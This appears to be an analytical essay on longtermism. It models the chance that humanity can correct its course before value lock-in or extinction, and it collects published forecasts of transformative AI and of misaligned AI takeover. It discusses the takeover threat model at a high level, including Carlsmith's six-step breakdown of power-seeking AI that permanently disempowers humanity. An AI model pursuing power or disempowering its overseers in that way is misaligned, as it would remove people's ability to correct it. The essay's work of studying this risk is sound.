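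MacAskill's views on timing changed a great deal between 2022 and 2025. In *What We Owe the Future*, he gave a 30 percent chance to faster-than-exponential economic growth this century and about 3 percent to a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones. *My take on What We Owe the Future* adds these together and infers a credence of about 33 percent in transformative AI by 2100. If that reading is right, the odds he gave in 2022 for the rest of the century were close to those he gave in 2025 for the next ten years, though the events aren't quite the same. In the book's *End Notes*, he warned that his credences were very likely to change, and that he would probably disagree with several of them by the time the book came out.

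In 2022, he gave stagnation a 35 percent chance and considered it more likely than fast growth. The reviewer gave stagnation only a 5 percent chance, and transformative AI by 2100 an 80 percent chance. Samotsvety, a forecasting group that included the reviewer, put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at 81 percent, assuming no catastrophe came first. The group also gave AGI a 32 percent chance within 20 years. The Metaculus forecast of 77 percent by 2045 covers a similar period, though the definitions of AGI may differ.

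All these forecasts date from 2025 or earlier, so they leave out the AI progress of 2026. Because t in S(t) is measured from AI's arrival, an earlier arrival moves the whole curve closer to the present. It changes the curve's shape only if it has some further effect, such as leaving governments less prepared. But an earlier arrival does raise the chance that the window closes by a fixed date such as 2100, and nearly all published estimates of lock-in use a fixed date.

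### Whether lock-in happens this century

Karnofsky gave one of the few numerical estimates of lock-in itself, in the Cold Takes post *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*. If this century brings PASTA, his term for AI that automates scientific and technological progress, he gives "at least a 25% chance" that enough values also become locked in during the century to make it the most important ever for all intelligent life in the galaxy. He has in mind highly stable societies that would fill the galaxy for billions of years.

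Karnofsky distinguishes this from a weaker claim, that this century is the most important one for humanity because people as we know them stop being the main force in events. That could happen without anything being permanent. He gives the weaker claim at least even odds, and says he doesn't mean to be precise and that the 25 percent is half of that figure.

The estimate is conditional on AI, so applying it to the century as a whole requires a forecast of AI's arrival. *My take on What We Owe the Future* reports that Karnofsky gave transformative AI about a 67 percent chance by 2100. If we treat PASTA and transformative AI as the same event, the two figures imply at least a 17 percent chance of galaxy-wide lock-in this century. Using the 90 percent from Metaculus instead would give at least 22 percent.

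Karnofsky's 25 percent doesn't fix a closing rate either, because the rate depends on when AI arrives. If AI arrives in 2045, a 25 percent chance of lock-in by 2100 corresponds to a half-life of about 130 years. If it arrives in 2080, only 20 years remain and the half-life is 48 years. These illustrative figures assume a constant rate, and they are upper limits because Karnofsky says "at least" 25 percent. His standard for lock-in is also demanding, since people on Earth could lose the power to change course well before anyone's values had filled a galaxy.

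*Beyond Existential Risk*, another Forethought paper, calls lock-in this century "reasonably likely" and at least as likely as extinction. Lock-in here means that civilization enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, or starts on a path to one. Only the comparison with extinction can be turned into a number, which depends on the extinction risk one assumes. At the Stern Review's extinction rate of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of lock-in over 75 years would be at least 7 percent, and a higher extinction rate would raise that minimum.

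Estimates of AI takeover are more numerous. A takeover that permanently disempowers humanity closes the window for people, so the window is at least as likely to close as such a takeover is to happen. (A takeover that kills everyone counts as extinction instead.) Besides MacAskill's 3 percent by 2100, the review lists 25 percent from Samotsvety and 35 percent from the reviewer. Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote a report on power-seeking AI, first gave 5 percent by 2070 and had raised his estimate to more than 10 percent by May 2022. Of the people who reviewed his report, Daniel Kokotajlo gave 65 percent by 2070 and Nate Soares more than 77 percent.

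The reviewer's 35 percent comes from Carlsmith's method, which breaks the catastrophe into six steps and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. The reviewer's probabilities were:

- 80 percent that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act well enough to gain power
- 85 percent that people have strong incentives to build and use it
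- 75 percent that safe versions are much harder to build than versions that only look safe
- 90 percent that some systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion in damage
- 80 percent that they permanently disempower humanity
- 95 percent that this is an existential catastrophe

Multiplying all the steps gives 35 percent, and multiplying only the first five gives 37 percent. The second figure is the one that matters for the window, because people who have permanently lost power can't correct their course even if the AI turns out to govern well.

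Forecasters disagree about takeover partly because they disagree about when AI will arrive. Samotsvety's estimate of 25 percent is more than eight times MacAskill's 3 percent. Dividing each estimate by that forecaster's own probability of transformative AI by 2100 gives 31 percent and 9 percent, which is less than a fourfold gap. MacAskill's later views on timing would probably have narrowed the gap further.

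Even so, the estimates differ widely. At a constant rate starting in 2022, takeover alone would give the window a half-life of about 1,800 years on MacAskill's figure, 190 years on Samotsvety's and less than 23 years on Soares's. These half-lives are again conversions, not published results. If the highest estimates of takeover risk are right, there is little need to estimate other kinds of lock-in, because the window would probably close before people could entrench anything. If the lowest are right, nearly all the danger comes from what people do with AI they control, and fewer estimates of that danger exist.

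### Competition as a source of change

In a Cold Takes post on the weak points of his argument, Karnofsky calls his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says no detailed technical report supports it. He then offers reasons why no past ruler kept a society fixed. Rulers died, new generations had different values, and governments could monitor only a little of what went on. Droughts and shortages upset their plans, and many governments wanted to improve their societies rather than preserve them. Karnofsky thinks advanced technology could weaken all these sources of change, especially if society consists of digital people (minds that run on computers). Whoever controls the computers could then reset the whole environment whenever something important changed.

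Competition between societies is harder to remove. A government with complete control at home can still lose a war. Karnofsky credits this objection to Overcoming Bias, the blog of the economist Robin Hanson, and accepts that competition might keep the world changing indefinitely. But he replies that competition could also end in several ways. Whoever automated research a few months before everyone else might soon be the equivalent of several centuries ahead. Major powers that feared this might sign a treaty to divide up the galaxy and never enter one another's territory. Or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack.

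Hanson returned to the subject in 2022 in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias post responding to *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that MacAskill mixes up two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids any deviation. In the other, nobody takes over, but long competition makes the fittest values the most common.

Hanson finds the takeover story unconvincing because immortality is not enough to produce it. Immortal beings could keep competing, as people once thought individual bacteria did. Immortality also doesn't keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members by centuries, yet their values often change a lot. Software can last indefinitely, but it still stops working well as the world around it changes. Hanson thinks only a single AI that very quickly becomes more capable than everyone else combined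 could do what MacAskill fears, and he has long doubted that this will happen. Even if it did, he expects Earth's rulers would face competition from expanding alien civilizations in roughly a billion years.

Some evidence in *AGI and Lock-in* supports his point about immortality. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, evidently because most dictators lose power for other reasons. But the economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Removing death might therefore matter most for regimes that had already dealt with their rivals.

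*AGI and Lock-in* also answers the argument about changing values. Besides checking later versions against the stored original, an institution could brief several copies of that original in different ways before an important decision, then have them discuss the question and vote, so that a random change in one copy would make no difference. If some line of thought kept producing doubts about the institution's principles, a cautious institution could forbid it, even if that ended progress in philosophy. Firms and nations have never had such tools. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say they can't rule out every source of drift. They are therefore less certain about this part of their argument, the part Hanson doubts, than about storing information or defending against outsiders.

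Competition would not necessarily keep the window open, though. Karnofsky describes three kinds of long-run future. In the first, governments lock in whatever they choose. In the second, unrestrained competition fills the galaxy with the most productive and aggressive beings, who may do little except strive for resources. In the third, the future stays open, perhaps because people deliberately prevented the other two. Even if people in the second future saw that they were heading somewhere bad, they could not change course, because any group that stopped competing would lose to those that continued. Karnofsky supposes, purely as an example, that the three kinds are equally likely, which would give the window a two-in-three chance of closing.

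MacAskill favors a long reflection in which people debate their values in safety before they do anything irreversible, with limits on how far any one country or culture can outgrow the rest. Hanson also objects that any central power strong enough to enforce this could fix the world's values itself. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under free competition. If he is right, an institution designed to keep the window open could instead raise the closing rate. MacAskill recognizes part of this problem, which he calls the lock-in paradox. He says that preventing a thorough lock-in of values may require locking in some institutions first.

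### How much a lock-in would fix, and for how long

*AGI and Lock-in* mainly discusses what AGI would make possible, and only briefly what is likely. Its central claim is that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an AGI-based institution and let it defend itself, that institution could pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a civilization willing to give up growth and new technology could stay as it was. Over billions of years it would have to leave Earth, and it might meet aliens. Setting aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they say their arguments should persuade readers that the chance is at least 20 percent. They are not predicting that anyone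 will build an institution to keep a society this stable, and they allow that almost nobody might want to create something they couldn't later change.

*Until the stars burn out*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how long a lock-in would last. If a lock-in has a constant chance k of ending in any year, its expected length is 1/k − 1 years. The post puts k between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 trillion, a guess made with about 50 percent confidence. The expected length would then be between about 100,000 and 1 trillion years.

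By the post's own account, the basis for this range is thin. Its upper limit for k comes from computer and telephone systems designed to work 99.999 percent of the time. That standard measures temporary failures, whereas k concerns a permanent end. According to the post, a lock-in can also end because the AI in charge changes its mind, for instance if it finds a better way to reach its goals. Greater intelligence would therefore not always make a lock-in last longer.

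The average again depends almost entirely on the most stable case. If the two limits are equally likely, the expected length is 500 billion years, but the lock-in has only about a 50 percent chance of lasting a million years. Even the shorter limit is discouraging for people hoping to regain control. The rate k also differs from the rate at which a window reopens, because a lock-in that ends in a catastrophe may leave nobody able to choose.

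Lock-in can also be partial. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers a future in which groups with different values divide up space roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins. Each group might keep its share forever. If only some of them use it well, the future could be worth anything from almost nothing to almost everything that was possible. Outsiders could not correct a badly run region, though people in a well-run one might stay free to change their minds. A single probability of lock-in can't describe a future in which the window has closed in some places and not in others.

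### The delay after AI's arrival

The table sorts the main estimates by what they measure.

| Source | When AI arrives | Whether lock-in happens | How long after AI | How much it fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, cited by Forethought | AGI: 77% by 2045, 90% by 2100 | – | – | – |
| MacAskill, 2022, as read in *My take on What We Owe the Future* | About 33% by 2100 | AI takeover only: about 3% by 2100 | – | – |
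| MacAskill, 2025, for Forethought and its newsletter | Intelligence explosion starting within ten years: over 1 in 3 | – | – | About a third of expected variance by 2100, all causes |
| Samotsvety, 2022, in *My take on What We Owe the Future* | 81% by 2100 | AI takeover only: 25% by 2100 | – | – |
| Karnofsky, on Cold Takes | About 67% by 2100 | At least 25% this century, given PASTA | – | Values across the galaxy, for billions of years |
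| *Beyond Existential Risk* | – | "Reasonably likely" this century | – | – |
| *AGI and Lock-in* | – | – | – | Feasible for millions of years, perhaps trillions |
| *Until the stars burn out* | – | – | – | Expected length of 100,000 to 1 trillion years |

None of these estimates gives a probability distribution for the time between AI's arrival and lock-in, which S(t) requires. To supply one, forecasters would have to assume that transformative AI has arrived and humanity has survived, then estimate the probability that people can still change course after 5, 20 or 100 years.

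Several of the same sources do give reasons to expect a short or a long delay. *AGI and Lock-in* gives one reason to expect a short delay. AGI could speed up technological change and shifts of power so much that a single year would bring a great deal of turmoil. Leaders who only wanted to stay safe for the rest of their own lives might therefore need far more stable institutions than any that exist today. Once they had built these, making them last much longer might take little extra effort.

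Space settlement, which might make the first claims to star systems permanent, could also come soon. MacAskill estimates that the sun's total energy output over a few minutes or hours would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Collecting that much energy would take an enormous industry in space, so the timing depends on how fast AI could build one.

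The delay could also be longer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow that, even after AGI exists, developers might need more time to make AI with goals stable enough for permanent institutions. They also see agreement between rival powers as a much bigger obstacle than cost. Some groups may be so unsure what they want that they prefer to leave the decision to later generations. Lock-in may also have no clear date if a society entrenches itself in stages as it becomes surer of its values, so forecasters who agreed about every stage might still disagree by centuries about when the window closed.

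The delay could be negative. MacAskill thinks lock-in escape velocity can probably already be reached, so a government that entrenched itself before transformative AI arrived might stay in power until AI made its position permanent. S(0) would then be below 1. A 10 percent chance that the window had closed before AI arrived would lower every later value of S(t) by a tenth.

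## A combined model of extinction, correction and lock-in

An open civilization can lose its chance to change course if the window closes or if humanity goes extinct first. The race between learning and closing omits extinction, while published models of extinction risk don't include the possibility that the window closes. The extinction models are still the natural starting point because they calculate a value for the whole future from a risk per year or per century.

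### How published models value survival

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, analyzes the simplest of these models and credits it to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human existence has the same value v, the risk of extinction per century is always r, and nothing of value follows extinction. Since the chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, the future is worth

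V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

A risk of 20 percent per century makes the future worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

Thorstad uses the model to challenge the idea that a higher risk makes prevention more valuable. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f, while leaving later risks unchanged, adds fr to the chance of surviving the century. Survival secures the value of this century and the expected value of everything after it, which total v + V, or v ÷ r. The gain is therefore fr × v ÷ r = fv, which doesn't depend on r. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century's value whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent.

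Value may also grow over time. If the Nth century is worth N² times as much as the present one, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5v when the risk is 20 percent per century, but 5 million v when it is 0.02 percent. The cut is enormously valuable only if later risk is low. People who think the present risk is high can still assign it such a value if they accept the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which the risk will fall sharply if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad argues that the hypothesis is probably false, and shows that a large value also requires the perils to end soon. If the risk is 20 percent per century during the perils and 0.1 percent afterward, then by Thorstad's formula the same cut is worth about 16v if the perils last two centuries, and 0.4v if they last twenty.

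Sittler, whom later papers cite as Adamczewski, multiplies three factors for each future period: the probability P(t) that civilization reaches it, the expected number of beings N(t) alive then, and the average value Q(t) of their lives. If numbers and quality stay constant, only the expected duration matters. At a risk of 1 percent per century, the expected duration is 99 centuries, and the first 69 centuries contribute half of it. The expected duration is much longer if some event permanently lowers the risk. If the risk drops from 10 percent to 0.1 percent after a thousand years, halving this century's risk adds 19.5 centuries, compared with half a century if the risk stayed constant.

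Such a drop is more plausible if a few causes produce most of the danger, because a civilization that has lasted a thousand centuries has probably dealt with them. It is less plausible if each new technology brings its own danger. Sittler calculates that 500 technologies with an independent risk of 1 percent each would leave a 0.6 percent chance of surviving them all. Similarly, a drop in the closing rate is more plausible if there are only a few routes to lock-in than if every new technology may open another.

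Sittler's third factor is the most relevant to lock-in. Under a permanent totalitarian regime, people survive, so P(t) stays high while Q(t) is low or negative. The model can therefore describe a bad fixed future, but only as a path specified in advance. It has no term for the chance that people will leave that path, or for the date after which they can't.

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's report for the research organization Rethink Priorities, measures time in years and lets risk and value change in almost any way. The risk can decay, for instance, or rise again during several "great filters", periods of unusual danger. The report adds persistence, the number of years for which an action keeps the risk down. In one example, the risk of extinction is 0.22 percent a year for a century and 0.01 percent a year from then until year 10,000. Halving the risk for five years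 is then worth 28.6 years of a world like ours.

Each extra year that an effect lasts adds less value than the one before, and Muñoz Morán doubts that effects often last more than 50 years. The assumed growth of value matters far more. Lowering the risk by one ten-thousandth of its level for five years during a time of perils is worth 0.009 of a present year if value stays constant, and about 55,000 present years if value grows with the cube of time. Muñoz Morán gives every path positive value, however, and leaves option value and negative futures to later work.

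A Markov chain, which is a set of states with a probability or rate for each move between them, can represent setbacks and recoveries. *Two tools for rethinking existential risk*, a post on LessWrong, uses one to estimate humanity's chance of becoming a secure interstellar civilization. With one set of rough inputs, the chance is 52 percent today, 78 percent once people have settled other planets, and 23 percent after a collapse to preindustrial technology. Such a collapse would then reduce the chance by 56 percent as much as extinction would. David Denkenberger, who reviewed the post, supplied inputs for a more detailed version that put that figure at 27 percent. Both versions treat every interstellar civilization as equally valuable, so an interstellar tyranny counts as a complete success.

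*Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains* models a world that can move between states at any moment, at given hazard rates. Some states are absorbing, meaning the world can never leave them. The post combines Ord's risk estimates from *The Precipice* with its own assumptions about timing, and gets a total existential risk of 17.8 percent over a century. Nuclear war considered alone has a 0.1 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, but eliminating it would lower the total by only 0.08 percentage points, because some of the worlds that escaped it would suffer another catastrophe instead. All the absorbing states in the post's model are disasters. A reader commented that the term "absorbing" reminded them of lost option value, and a model of the window can build on that by including absorbing states that differ in value.

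### Differences that later events erase

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* comes closest to modeling correction. It is about whether an action today can predictably improve the world more than a thousand years from now. Suppose the action makes it more likely that an intelligent civilization exists at that date. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilization it saved. Or, if humanity had died out, aliens or another species on Earth might have founded a civilization anyway. After either event, the state of the world no longer depends on whether anyone took the action.

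Tarsney calls these exogenous nullifying events. If they arrive at a constant rate of ν a year, the chance that the action still makes a difference after t years is e^(−νt), so ν works like a discount rate on the action's benefits.

Tarsney compares spending $1 million on reducing existential risk with spending it on public health, where it would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. On deliberately cautious assumptions, reducing existential risk does more good if ν is below about 1 in 7,400 a year and civilization settles space, or if ν is below about 1 in 83 million a year and civilization stays on Earth. Uncertainty about ν raises the expected value of reducing existential risk, for the same reason that uncertainty about the closing rate flattens S(t). The effect is so large that even small credences in a low ν and in space settlement can make it the better option, which Tarsney finds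 somewhat troubling.

Later correction is a nullifying event for reforms of institutions or values. If a campaign blocks a bad constitution that people would have repealed 50 years later, the campaign's main effect ends after 50 years. Tarsney suspects that such reforms have a higher ν than efforts to prevent extinction, because later people can more easily undo them or achieve them anyway.

That is plausible while the window is open, but lock-in would stop the erasing. Suppose later events erase a reform at a rate of 2 percent a year. If that rate, ν, stays constant forever, the reform has a 14 percent chance of still mattering after a century and almost none after a millennium. If the window also closes at a rate of 1.39 percent a year, and nothing can erase the reform after that, it has a 41 percent chance of becoming permanent. Tarsney mentions that some institutions or values may become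 very hard to change after a certain time, but the paper's models leave this out.

None of these models, then, lets the power to correct expire.

### Three outcomes

The smallest model that does so starts with an open civilization when transformative AI arrives. Three events then compete, each at a constant rate, and whichever comes first settles the future:

- Humanity goes extinct, at rate r. This has a value of 0.
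- People correct civilization's course, at rate μ. The future is then worth C.
- The window closes before any correction, at rate λ. The fixed future is worth F.

The model and the figures calculated from it are illustrations built on stated assumptions, not published results.

To find the value V of an open civilization, consider a very short time dt. Correction happens in that time with probability μ dt, closing with probability λ dt, and extinction with probability r dt. If none of them happens, civilization is still open and its prospects are still worth V. So

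V = μC dt + λF dt + [1 − (r + λ + μ) dt] × V

Subtracting V from both sides and dividing by dt gives

V = (μC + λF) ÷ (r + λ + μ)

Extinction has zero value, so it adds nothing to the numerator, but its rate adds to the denominator. The chance of correction is μ ÷ (r + λ + μ), which is the race formula with extinction added as a third possible outcome.

Let r be 0.002 a year, or 18 percent a century, which is close to Thorstad's pessimistic figure. Let μ be 0.02 a year, so that learning would take 50 years on average, and let C be 100. A fixed future could be worth 10, which would waste most of what was possible, or −20, which would be worse than extinction.

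| Half-life of the window | Extinct | Corrected | Fixed | V if F = 10 | V if F = −20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2% | 22% | 76% | 29 | 7 |
| 50 years | 6% | 56% | 39% | 60 | 48 |
| 200 years | 8% | 79% | 14% | 80 | 76 |

(The percentages may not add up to 100 because of rounding.)

If the half-life is 200 years, which fixed future people expect makes little difference, because they will probably avoid both. If it is 10 years, the choice between the two accounts for more than three-quarters of the value of survival.

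If F is −20, survival has a negative expected value once λ × 20 exceeds μ × 100. That happens when λ is above 0.1 a year, or a half-life below about 7 years. For any negative F, the break-even half-life is 0.693 × |F| ÷ (μC), where |F| is F without its minus sign. If the fixed future were as bad as the corrected one is good, at −100, the break-even half-life would be 35 years.

The extinction rate does not appear in this condition. A higher r moves V closer to zero but can't change its sign. Two people who disagree only about the risk of extinction should therefore agree on whether survival is better than extinction, though not on how much better or worse it is.

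In the race between learning and closing, doubling the learning rate had the same effect on the odds as halving the closing rate. When extinction is included, doubling the learning rate helps slightly more. With a half-life of 10 years and F = 10, it raises V to 42, while halving the closing rate raises V to 41. The difference arises because faster learning brings correction sooner, which ends the period in which an open civilization can go extinct, while slower closing prolongs that period.

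### When early closure is an improvement

Even a window that never closed would not be worth the full 100. With λ at zero, V is μC ÷ (r + μ), or about 91, because extinction comes before correction 9 percent of the time. The general formula is a weighted average of this figure and F:

V = w × 91 + (1 − w) × F, where w = (r + μ) ÷ (r + λ + μ)

The weight w is the chance that correction or extinction happens before the window closes. A shorter window lowers w and moves V away from 91 and toward F. It therefore lowers the value of survival whenever

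F < Cμ ÷ (r + μ)

Differentiating V with respect to λ gives the same condition. With these numbers, a faster closing rate lowers V if the fixed future is worth less than 91 and raises it if the fixed future is worth more.

If F is 95, survival is worth 91.5 when the window has a half-life of 200 years and 94 when the half-life is 10 years. A civilization that settles early gives up 5 units it might have gained by learning more, but it avoids a 9 percent chance of going extinct while waiting.

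The threshold depends on the extinction rate during the wait and on how long learning takes. If extinction were ten times as likely, at 2 percent a year, any fixed future worth more than 50 would justify closing early. The threshold would also fall to 50 if learning took 500 years on average. At an extinction rate of 0.02 percent a year, the fixed future would have to be worth 99.

This exception is easy to abuse, because anyone who wants to entrench a regime can claim that it is good enough. But F is the average value of the futures that might result, not the value the regime's supporters hope for. If they have a 90 percent chance of creating a future worth 95 and a 10 percent chance of creating one worth −20, F is 83.5, and they should keep the window open. To justify closing it, they would need to be more than 96 percent sure of creating the better future.

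Closing the window must also make people safer. A society that could no longer change course might still destroy itself, or be too rigid to respond to a new danger, and F has to include those risks. There may also be better ways to gain safety. Halving the extinction rate while leaving the window open forever would raise V from 91 to slightly more than 95, which is better than settling at once for a future worth 95.

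### Rates that change

The closing rate is unlikely to be constant, but the weighted average does not need it to be. As long as r and μ are constant, V still lies between 91 and F for any curve S(t), and only the weight changes:

w = (r + μ) × ∫ e^(−(r + μ)t) × S(t) dt

The threshold for harmful closure therefore stays at 91 whatever the curve's shape. The next table gives the value of survival at F = −20 for the four curves with a 50 percent chance that the window is open at year 50.

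| Shape of S(t) | V if learning takes 50 years on average | V if it takes 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate of 1.39% a year | 48 | −4 |
| Deadline at an unknown date in the first century | 46 | −8 |
| 3.45% a year for 20 years, then 0.01% | 45 | 16 |
| 20% chance of never closing, otherwise 1.96% a year | 49 | 3 |

As in the race, the shape of the curve matters mainly when people learn slowly. In the combined model, when learning is slow, the shape determines whether survival is better than extinction.

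A constant learning rate is a more serious simplification. If nobody can correct anything for the first 20 years, the values in the last column of the three-outcome table fall from 7, 48 and 76 to −13, 30 and 67. The break-even half-life rises from 7 years to about 19.

The extinction rate might instead fall over time, as the time of perils hypothesis predicts. Waiting would then become safer, so the threshold for an acceptable lock-in would rise. A fixed future worth 95 could be acceptable during the perils but not after them.

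When a rate is uncertain, the result should be calculated for each possible rate and then averaged, as it was for S(t). With equal credence in half-lives of 10 and 200 years and F at −20, this makes survival worth 41, while putting the average closing rate into the formula gives only 22. A commenter on the Markov chain post raised a similar objection to its use of Ord's figures, which already include uncertainty about the underlying rates.

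Constant rates also imply that a state has no memory, so the chance of leaving it doesn't depend on how long civilization has been there. *Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains* accepts this for existential risks, on the grounds that any memory effects are probably minor. Memory effects are harder to dismiss for lock-in. If MacAskill's idea of escape velocity is right, a regime that has ruled for 30 years is harder to remove than one that has ruled for three, but the three-outcome model counts civilization as equally open in both cases. As a partial remedy, the post suggests adding "elevated" states, such as a world that has warmed by 3°C, that make a catastrophe more likely without being catastrophes themselves. An entrenched but still removable regime could be another, with a higher closing rate and a lower learning rate.

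### Rates that move together

The formula assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the three processes don't affect each other and that F doesn't depend on how quickly the window closes.

With the equal mixture of half-lives of 10 and 200 years, survival is worth 41 if every fixed future is worth −20. If the fixed future is instead worth −50 where the window closes quickly and 10 where it closes slowly, the average is still −20, but survival is worth only 32. The fast window closes before correction or extinction 76 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the slow one, so most lock-ins are the bad ones and the average lock-in is worth −41. This is the covariance problem again, so the F in the formula has to be an average over the lock-ins that actually occur.

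A single policy can also change several rates. Sittler notes that halving the risk of extinction this century might require giving up new technologies or accepting much stronger security and surveillance. The surveillance would lower r, but it could also raise λ by helping a government entrench itself, and lower μ by silencing critics who would have noticed the government's mistakes. An agreement between rival powers to limit dangerous weapons might instead reduce the risk of both extinction and lock-in. Judging a policy by one rate alone can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion, even when the estimate for that rate is accurate.

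The processes might also trigger one another. A group's attempt to seize permanent control could start a war that kills everyone, so extinction would be most likely when lock-in was near. Constant, independent rates can't represent such a crisis.

### More than one correction

Rozendal worries about a series of crucial considerations, each reversing the verdict of the last. This is a problem for a model in which one correction is enough. Suppose instead that people need several corrections in a row, each with an average wait of 50 years, and that the window can close before any of them. We can find the value of survival by working backward. The last stage is worth V as before, and that V then replaces C in the stage before it.

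If the window has a half-life of 50 years and F is −20, survival is worth 48 if people need one correction, 19 if they need two, 3 if they need three and −6 if they need four. With a half-life of 200 years, survival is still worth 30 if they need four. With a half-life of 10 years, it is worth −14 even if they need only two.

These figures are too pessimistic if each correction also improves the future that people would be stuck with. With a half-life of 50 years, survival would be worth 32 instead of 19 if the first of two corrections raised F from −20 to 40. Correcting the worst errors early can therefore be valuable even if people never correct the rest.

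Corrections can also be mistaken. If one in five were an irreversible error that produced a future worth −20, the average result of a correction would be worth 76 instead of 100, and survival with one supposed correction would be worth 35 instead of 48.

The model also treats correction as a final state. In reality, a corrected civilization that keeps its power to change course could use it badly and drift back toward a bad future, and one that gives up that power would be stuck with any mistakes in the correction. C has to account for both risks, so it should be lower than the value of the best future people could reach.

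### Value before an outcome

In Thorstad's model, all value builds up century by century, whereas the three-outcome model counts nothing until an event settles the future. The two are easy to combine. If an open civilization produces value at a rate of u a year, then

V = (u + μC + λF) ÷ (r + λ + μ)

When μ and λ are both zero, V is u ÷ r, which is Thorstad's simple model in continuous time. With a risk of 20 percent a century, the future is then worth about 4.5 centuries instead of 4, because the continuous version includes the part of the final century before extinction.

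On the rates used here, civilization remains in its open, uncorrected state for an average of 11, 28 or 39 years, depending on the half-life. How much those years matter depends on the size of C relative to the value of the present, which Thorstad's formula can supply. Suppose years before and after correction are equally good. If a corrected civilization faces a 0.1 percent risk of extinction per century, C is the value of 999 centuries, and the open years add less than 0.1 to V. If the risk is 20 percent per century, C is the value of only four centuries, and the open years add 7 when the half-life is 50 years, raising V from 48 to 55 at F = −20.

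The open years could also be bad. Someone who counts the suffering of farmed animals may think u is already negative, and it could become much more negative if people settled space before correcting their course. A negative u lowers the threshold for harmful closure, because the condition becomes F < (u + μC) ÷ (r + μ). At u = −0.5 a year, for example, the threshold falls from 91 to 68. Ending a harmful period early then has some value in itself, even if the future that follows is well short of the best.

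## What a short window does to the case for preventing extinction

The case for preventing extinction rests on two separate grounds. One is that the future will be good on average even if nobody ever corrects its course. The other is the option value argument, which says that survivors can discover that the course is bad and change it. A short window weakens only the option value argument, so how much it changes someone's conclusion depends on how heavily they rely on that argument.

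### Three people and one window

Rearranging the three-outcome formula puts the two grounds in separate terms:

V = (1 − chance of extinction) × F + chance of correction × (C − F)

The first term is what survival would be worth if every future stayed uncorrected, and the second is what correction adds. At the rates used so far, the chance of correction is 79 percent when the window has a half-life of 200 years and 22 percent when it is 10 years. The shorter window cuts the second term by almost three-quarters. It slightly raises the first term, because civilization spends less time in the open state, the only state in which extinction can occur in the model.

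The table applies the formula to three invented people. All the calculations from the formula in this section are illustrations, not published results.

| | Fixed future (F) | Corrected future (C) | V at 10 years | V at 50 years | V at 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist about uncorrected futures | 80 | 100 | 83 | 87 | 89 |
| Someone near zero | 0 | 100 | 22 | 56 | 79 |
| Someone with a downside-focused view | −20 | 10 | −13 | −2 | 5 |

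The length of the window makes little difference to the optimist. Even at a half-life of 10 years, survival is worth 83, and about 95 percent of that value comes from futures that would have been good anyway.

For someone who thinks fixed futures are worth about zero on average, all the value of survival comes from correction, so a short window removes most of it. At a half-life of 10 years, survival is still better than extinction as long as fixed futures are worth more than −29 on average, which leaves some room for error. If learning took 500 years instead of 50, that limit would rise to −3, and a slightly more pessimistic estimate would reverse the conclusion.

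The downside-focused person values the corrected future at only 10, because creating good lives counts for little on this view. Survival is then worth choosing only if the half-life exceeds 69 years. The threshold may need to be higher still, because the formula gives every future the same chance of correction, whereas Gloor expects the worst futures to be the hardest to correct.

### Would an uncorrected future be good?

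Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that reducing extinction risk is positive, mainly for reasons other than option value, which they consider small. They first extrapolate from the present, imagining that people spread into space along with farmed and wild animals. In their model, this future has positive value if each creature is weighted by its number of neurons, but negative value if the weight is the square root of that number, which makes insects and other small animals count for more.

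Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more trust in an argument about what future agents will want. Those agents' preferences about the world could match the ones we would hold after reflection, be unrelated to them, or be their exact opposite. They think opposite preferences are unlikely because there are so many other things to want. An AI that wants only paperclips has no particular aversion to flourishing lives. So if anyone deliberately fills the universe with things we care about, those things will probably be good by our standards. The argument works even if most futures aren't good, as long as the good ones contain more value than the bad ones contain harm. They expect this to be true because few agents would put many resources into causing harm for its own sake.

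But they acknowledge that indifferent agents could do enormous damage through side effects, as factory farming does. The argument is also weaker for anyone who thinks a good future needs many things at once, such as freedom, knowledge and friendship as well as pleasure. Intense pain, however, is bad by itself. A civilization with unrelated goals could therefore produce a great deal of suffering by accident and hardly anything of value.

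Reflection may not fix this, because civilizations that spread widely are likely to have values that favor spreading, and their members might keep those values after long thought, even if spreading harms the beings they create. On a strongly downside-focused view, the argument fails because deliberately created happiness can't make up for extreme suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that settling space has a positive expected value on most, but not an overwhelming majority, of the views that judge outcomes by well-being.

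This disagreement is about F, the value of a fixed future. People who accept the argument from preferences are close to the optimist in the table, so they have little reason to worry about a short window. People who reject the argument have to rely on correction.

### If someone else takes humanity's place

So far, extinction has counted as having zero value, which assumes that nobody would replace humanity. MacAskill's estimates in *Persistent Path-Dependence* imply only about a one-in-four chance that nobody would.

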